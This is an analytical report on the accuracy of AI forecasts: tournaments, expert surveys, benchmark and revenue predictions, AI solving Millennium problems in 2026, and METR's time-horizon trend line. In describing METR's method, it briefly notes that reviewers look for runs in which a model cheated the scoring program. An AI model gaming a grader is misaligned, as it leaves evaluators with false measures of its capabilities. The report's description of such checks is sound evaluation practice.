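The climate questions help explain why the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their errors smaller on AI and larger on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts might therefore reflect insight, or just the optimism of people forecasting their own field.

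Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, and both algorithms do well on such questions. The median of everyone's answers was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was no good evidence that even the median beat the trend algorithm. Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

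### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The institute had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust. The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If accurate short-term forecasters had leaned towards one of these views, that would have been some reason to believe it.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.1 or more, so the result is evidence against a strong relationship but doesn't rule out a weak one. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. One could still argue that accuracy on AI questions matters more, but four outcomes with a common cause are too few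 to test this.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of debate also failed to materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely about distant dates because nobody would be able to embarrass them by showing they were wrong.

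Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up study in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Its 22 participants were either very worried about AI, with an average risk estimate of about 25%, or very sceptical, with an average of about 0.1%. They looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. The best question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so they disagreed mostly about what would happen next, and how soon.

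The XPT's experts and superforecasters weren't random samples. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruists, a community in which concern about AI risk is common. One participant wrote afterwards that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster although they had no track record as one. If this happened often, the tournament understated what real superforecasters can do.

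### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, many people were asking whether AI progress had stalled. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers for dated forecasts. Epoch AI later graded this survey of 421 people. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and recruited respondents mostly through social media and a newsletter.

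These respondents had much more experience with AI than the typical superforecaster. Epoch AI reports that 73% had professional or academic experience in the field, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the figures when the survey opened, the median forecasts and the results at the end of 2025.

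| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
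| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the AI system's starting code, and 1 is that of a strong solution by human experts. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had raised the record score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards. These errors offset each other, which produced a combined median of 40%. If the survey had closed in mid-December, before the announcement, the median would have been another large underestimate.

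Some of the outcomes are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and nobody had run the test on some of the strongest models available in December. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The survey's graders first recorded the final OSWorld score as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of a 60% forecast from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

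On SWE-bench, the respondents were too optimistic. Some expected scores to rise quickly through the steep part of the curve, and some pointed out that AI companies work hard on this benchmark. Others may have started from a figure that was too high. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but AI Digest didn't accept that score because the model had five attempts at each problem, and the valid record in December was 62%.

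### Why the revenue forecasts were so far off

Respondents underestimated revenue partly because AI Digest gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error arose because revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. Many respondents had assumed that past growth of two or three times a year would continue, but growth sped up.

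An outdated figure also seems to have caused part of the Cybench error. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for a model called o1. Adding the forecast gain in log-odds to 45% instead of 35% gives a prediction of 71%, which would remove nearly half of the 20-point error.

The revenue forecast also looks less accurate than the benchmark forecasts because revenue has no ceiling, while a benchmark score that starts at 55% can't double. A fairer comparison uses log-odds for benchmark scores and the logarithm of dollars for revenue. On these scales, measured from the survey's starting figures, the median respondent anticipated about 52% of the rise on Cybench, 73% of the rise on OSWorld and 66% of the growth in revenue. The two scales aren't strictly equivalent, but by this measure the revenue underestimate was ordinary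 and the Cybench underestimate was the largest.

There are still good reasons to expect one-year benchmark forecasts to do better. Companies publish scores every few months and train their models to raise them, and the respondents followed these results closely. To forecast revenue, they also had to predict how many customers would pay and how much. Epoch AI suggests that respondents had worse data about AI's effects in the world than about its test scores. That fits the answers to the question on public concern, where many respondents seem to have picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

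The respondents also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and chemical risk. Many had argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, which was probably right. But the company's criteria also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training, and the respondents gave this too little weight. Epoch AI counts the question as a yes, which is debatable, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and AI Digest initially planned to leave the question unresolved.

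Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third of the 421. According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and the revenue forecast was about $17 billion. Cotra had misread the revenue question as asking for the year's total, but this made little difference because the forecast was a multiple of the starting figure supplied. In January 2026 Cotra forecast how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete by the end of that year. By early March the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*.

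Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were about as accurate. Those who expected this later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Why skill on world events did not carry over

| Forecasters | Time ahead | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 10 months | MATH 38 points too low, MMLU 10 points too low |
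| Hypermind, 2022 | 10 months | MATH within range, MMLU far too low |
| Metaculus, 2022 | 11 months | MATH and MMLU both within range |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2 to 3 years | Average of 9.7% on what happened |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 2 to 3 years | Average of 24.6% on what happened |
| AI Digest readers, 2024–25 | about a year | Between 20 points too low and 7 too high on four benchmarks |

The length of the forecast horizon can't be the main explanation for these results, although longer horizons do make forecasting harder. Hypermind's forecasters twice missed badly on forecasts of less than a year, while Metaculus and AI Digest's readers did much better over similar horizons. Familiarity with AI seems to matter more, but its effect is hard to separate from that of experience, because later forecasters had already seen the MATH record jump from 7% to 50%. At least one XPT participant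 cited that result as a warning not to underestimate progress again. Sarma and colleagues recommend more tournaments on intermediate milestones, and these would help to separate the two explanations.

*AIA Forecaster* notes that skill at forecasting in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others, and that experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields. The habits that work for forecasting world events seem particularly ill-suited to AI benchmarks. A superforecaster asked whether a government will fall can look up how often similar governments have fallen, and will usually do well to assume that little will change. On popular benchmarks, the best score rarely stays the same, there are few comparable cases to count, and each new training method makes earlier cases less relevant.

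Scepticism about hype probably made the forecasts worse too. Peter McCluskey, one of the XPT's superforecasters, recalled that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Someone who mostly knew AI from the news would have found decades of support for this view. In 2022 that suspicion led people to discount evidence that should have changed their minds, such as Minerva's score.

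General forecasting skill is still useful. In forecasts of the 2024 MATH score, the XPT's AI experts and Steinhardt had almost the same median, about 80%, but the experts set their 95th percentile at 95% and Steinhardt set his at 97.5%. Steinhardt attributes the difference to practice at calibration, since most novices make their intervals too narrow. The XPT's format may also partly explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters. A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The XPT's experts, by contrast, had chosen to take part, had to write down numbers and had a small financial incentive to get them right.

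## Expert surveys of 2024 and 2025 and the progress in mathematics

Forecasting contests attract people who like to forecast. The research group AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at the field's top venues, to learn what AI researchers in general expect. It has run this survey four times since 2016, with almost the same questions. More than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

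The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and people had solved only one before 2026. The surveyed researchers expected AI to need about 29 years to solve one, and it took 21 months. No other graded AI forecast appears to have missed by as many years.

### What the 2054 date means

In the 2023 survey round reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each person answered questions about four of 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the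 curves and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast.

A median of 2054 therefore doesn't mean that the researchers ruled out 2026. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median 29 years away would put

$$1-2^{-1.75/29}\approx 4\%$$

on the first 21 months. The true figure depends on the shape of the averaged curve, but it was probably a few percent.

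The forecast error is slightly larger under the survey's definition of "feasible", which counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, a Millennium problem may have been feasible in late 2025, less than a year after the researchers answered.

The 2023 respondents had put the same milestone, solving a famous mathematical problem, 27 years away, in about 2050. They expected AI to take 22 years just to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. The forecast date for the famous problem moved about four years later between the two rounds. With a few hundred answers per task, this shift could be noise, but the later respondents evidently hadn't taken the progress of 2024 as a sign that the milestone was getting closer.

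The wording of the questions can't explain an error this large. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 34 years, while those who named years for fixed probabilities expected it in 17. Even if better wording had halved the 29 years, the forecast would have been 2039.

The choice of respondents doesn't seem to explain the error either. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. That would have made the dates too early rather than too late. A simpler explanation is that most AI researchers are neither practised forecasters nor mathematicians. The survey's lead organiser writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as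 rough estimates.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the XPT, began surveying a fixed panel every month. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

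The panel, known as LEAP, was a more careful exercise than the AI Impacts survey and drew on people whom governments might consult. The table shows the experts' median forecasts and, for FrontierMath only, the public's as well. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress overall.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
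| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2030 | Experts 33% | Same |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | Experts 60% likely | Happened in September 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI systems on difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, experts surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025 forecast a score of 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025.

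The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentages. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. When the survey opened, each of the top four models had solved one, and between them they had solved three. The experts' 2026 forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. On such a small test, a difference of a few problems can put a forecast off by years.

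The FrontierMath error is harder to excuse because the benchmark has hundreds of problems and the score passed the experts' 2030 forecast more than three years early. Only 23% of the experts expected the score to reach 90% by 2030. Superforecasters disagreed about as sharply on programming, where the most optimistic quarter forecast at least 60% by 2030.

Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of the experts put the probability on the Millennium question above 81% and a quarter put it below 30%. Whether the median of 60% was a miss depends on how the experts spread it over time. At a constant yearly chance, 60% over 15 years comes to about 6% a year, so the median expert probably thought a solution within the next year very unlikely. The AI Impacts respondents were still more pessimistic. On the same assumption, their 2054 median implies roughly 32% by the end of 2040, close to the lower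 quartile of LEAP's experts. LEAP's question was easier because it also counted substantial help from AI, which may explain part of the difference.

### What AI proved in autumn 2026

The first Millennium problem solved by AI concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI proved that the flow can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists this among the year's resolved problems, along with the version without a force and the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of the prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models.

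In between, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. One paper settled whether any algorithm can determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. Another gave the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out.

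Specialists were as surprised as forecasters. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had considered the result on the zeta function "complete science fiction". The October results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical one used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

A wrong date for this milestone matters because some people had planned to treat it as a warning sign. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago many sceptics thought AI would solve Clay problems long before it became dangerous, and that they could start worrying then. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that people now replace that warning sign with something AI can't do yet. Anyone who had relied on the 2054 date to decide when to prepare would have expected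 to have almost three more decades.

### Why forecasters were late

Todd argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics said the article repeated company hype. Todd reviewed the article in October 2026 and concluded that about three of its projections for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four had been too slow. Todd had also joined LEAP in August 2025 and made formal forecasts there. Three of the five outcomes were within Todd's intervals, and the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far above them. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 was well above the panel's average but less than half the score AI had reached a year earlier.

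Todd blames two habits for the benchmark errors. One was measuring gains in percentage points instead of log-odds. On FrontierMath, for example, scores rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line would have predicted 66% for mid-September 2026, while extending it in log-odds would have predicted 87%, much closer to the actual 94%.

But the correction works only with the right starting point. Extrapolating from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024 gives 52% with a straight line and 54% with log-odds, because the two methods barely differ in the middle of the S-curve.

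The other habit was to expect a return to the slower trend from before 2024. In early 2025 the faster trend was still new, and Todd often forecast a value halfway between the two. This was reasonable given the limited evidence, since short bursts of progress often fade, but it meant the central forecast would be wrong whichever trend continued. Intervals wide enough to include both trends would have been better.

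Neither habit explains the 2054 date very well, because famous open problems have no score to extrapolate. The likelier cause is another assumption Todd admits to, that there was a large gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and having new ideas. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, a forecast that has a Brier penalty of 0.86 out of a possible 1.

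The gap turned out to be small, at least in time, since FrontierMath scores reached 94% in the same month that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Some of the new proofs also suggest why. Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts, recognised a favourite trick from his own papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. If much of new mathematics consists of finding the right combination of known methods, the gap is smaller than people assumed for a system that can draw on all of them and try many combinations. Sauer nevertheless called the solutions deeply creative, and two examples can't establish how the other proofs work.

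Forecasters may also have pictured an AI system that could solve famous problems in general, but the AI Impacts question required success on only one. A model could therefore reach the milestone with a low overall success rate. OpenAI's model solved or partly solved only about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave it.

### Whether anyone foresaw it

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted this kind of progress in mathematics. Todd names him as one of the few who did, and recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. If fifty public figures each make a bold prediction with an independent 5% chance of coming true, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be right.

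A person who always expects fast progress will also look good whenever progress is fast. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. He considers this a good record compared with everyone else's. Determining whether Schmidt has better judgment or is just more optimistic would require grading his other predictions, including forgotten ones.

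LEAP offers a fairer test because all its members recorded their forecasts in advance. The 23% of experts who expected FrontierMath scores to reach 90% by 2030 were closer than their colleagues, and the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe. But LEAP's questions, like the XPT's AI questions, are too closely related to count as independent tests.

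### Forecasts of jobs and economic growth

The panels did better on the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and none had appeared. They deserve some credit for distinguishing test scores from economic effects, since many people who expect rapid AI progress also expect rapid disruption. But this forecast was easier to get right, because national employment and output rarely change much within a year or two, and someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted the same.

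The mathematical results had little immediate economic value either. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of October's results, though he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them.

Forecasts of how much people would use and pay for AI were again too low. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. Todd's revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

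### How LEAP's members changed their minds

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated one of its first questions, which asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times. The table also includes two new questions about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

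| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

These revisions were modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as experts did and now expected faster progress on software tasks. Todd's conclusion that superforecasters underestimate AI more than experts do fits the 2025 forecasts better than these newer ones. All of these forecasts predate the autumn's mathematical results.

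The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the date by which the overall chance reaches 50% to roughly 2057. LEAP had not asked this question before, so the answer can't show whether experts had brought their AGI dates forward.

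The experts' forecasts for the end of 2026 already looked too low before the survey closed. When it opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implied that this length would double about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

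## METR's time horizon and the risks of extending a trend line

METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The rate is usually 50%, though LEAP asked about 80%. Time horizons have become the most influential trend line in AI forecasting. *AI 2027* extended the trend, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the scenario's publisher has called the measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Much of its appeal is that people who have never looked at a benchmark can understand two hours of work.

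### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR first times people on the tasks it gives to AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from one second to 16 hours. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions as the AI and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.

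METR next fits an S-curve to each model's results, with success falling as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time people need, $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. At $t=h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is $h\cdot4^{-1/\beta}$.

A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than its 80% horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least five times its 80% horizon. That implies a $\beta$ of at most 0.84. At $\beta=0.84$, a model completes about one in eight tasks that are ten times as long as its 50% horizon, and fails about one in eight that are a tenth as long as that horizon.

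A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always solved a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's human testers are new to each project, so someone who already knows the code might need much less than two hours for a two-hour task.

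To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, after $T$ months it is

$$H(T)=H_0\cdot2^{T/d}.$$

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used 228 tasks, gave almost the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

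Some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 165 days on the older task suite and 131 days on the newer one. The revision cut one GPT-4 version's horizon from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

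### Five hours in January 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives it as 4 hours 50 minutes, and later in January METR raised it to 5 hours 20 minutes. The table starts from five hours on 1 January and counts 167 hours as a month of full-time work.

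| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 16 hours | December 2028 |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023 | 35 hours | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 estimate | 50 hours | July 2027 |
| 2.9 months | Models since 2024 | 88 hours | March 2027 |

In January, a forecaster could have defended any row except the 3.6-month one, which METR had not yet published. Ajeya Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours.

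Seven weeks later, Cotra called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. At a seven-month doubling time, it would have been 6.4 hours.

That estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it didn't rule out the slow trend. Cotra didn't take the number literally and put more weight on the individual results. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four of those reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though such projects have unusually precise specifications.

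Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. A 12-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 82 hours after ten months, so the guess was in line with the faster trend. But the result is proportional to the starting estimate, so it is just as uncertain. The same calculation gives 36 hours from the bottom of the estimate's interval and about 450 from the top.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, only three hours above Cotra's January median and far below 100. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, while Cotra's second guess was about tasks like the old ones, so the measurement can't be used to tell which forecast was better. But Cotra's January forecast looked bad in March largely because of a number that METR could barely measure, and the November result makes it a poor example of an underestimate.

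### Why the error grows near the top

A horizon is easiest to measure when the suite has many tasks near that length and the model solves about half of them. METR's suite was becoming too easy for the 2026 models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26.

Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond nearly all the data, and METR must infer it from a few failures. If the long tasks typically take 16 hours and $\beta$ is 0.84, a model that solves 80% of them has a horizon of 83 hours, and one that solves 85% has a horizon of 126 hours. On 31 tasks, those scores differ by one or two solved tasks.

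Choices in the analysis also affect estimates more in this range. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a mistake in regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following random variation in the results too closely. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

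Saturation can therefore cause forecasting errors in either direction. On a benchmark scored in percentages, progress appears to stop. A time horizon has no ceiling, so a lucky run near saturation can add days to the estimate. Fitting a trend through that point then gives the wrong current level and growth rate.

Adding long tasks makes time horizon estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

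Long tasks are scarce because people have to be timed doing them, which is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the tasks needed to measure it become ten times as long each year, and timing people on the same number of tasks costs ten times as much.

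### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR's November update added some tasks that were much longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

Models did much worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

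An AI system that directed research would need this kind of judgment, so the results are evidence against treating a 27-hour horizon as equivalent to 27 hours of a researcher's work. They are less informative about the future, because a score of zero useful evaluations is on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where capability can improve with little change in the score. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

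Training methods are a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check answers immediately, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly covering those two fields. It found no acceleration on a fourth, a version of the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML in which models have no external tools, but there was little early data for comparison.

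The level of the horizon also depends heavily on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Opus 4.6 about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and GPT-4 24 minutes, about seven times METR's. Its doubling time, 4.8 months, is much closer to METR's estimates than its levels are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared fields as different as self-driving and computer use, and again growth looked similar while levels varied widely. The doubling time therefore seems to carry over to new kinds of work better than the horizon's length does, at least where tasks have clear measures of success.

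### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI agents. The extrapolations convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon. For the companies' own models, the converted 80% horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

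Naam also estimates the frontier's position on 1 September 2026, which converts to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These statements are compatible because a system that can do a task under human direction may still fail at it often.

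OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), gave a more precise figure. Agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

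Google's evidence suggests the same conclusion but concerns research speed rather than task length. The October safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, though parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

The 46% figure suggests a smaller gap than Naam's ratios do. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours and 80% of tasks that take 12 minutes, a curve of METR's form crosses 50% at roughly two hours. METR's 27 hours is about 13 times that. The gap is wider at 80% because success inside OpenAI falls more gradually with task length ($\beta$ is about 0.6). A gradual decline would be expected if success depends heavily on the kind of task, and it evidently does, since agents can handle training-run checks but not inference code.

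The largest of Naam's ratios also depend on a doubtful conversion. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours in spring. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about eight hours by 1 September, not 26.7. OpenAI's internal horizon is about 40 times shorter than eight hours, compared with 133 times shorter than 26.7. The smaller gap is still very large, and it is close to Naam's figure for OpenAI's own models.

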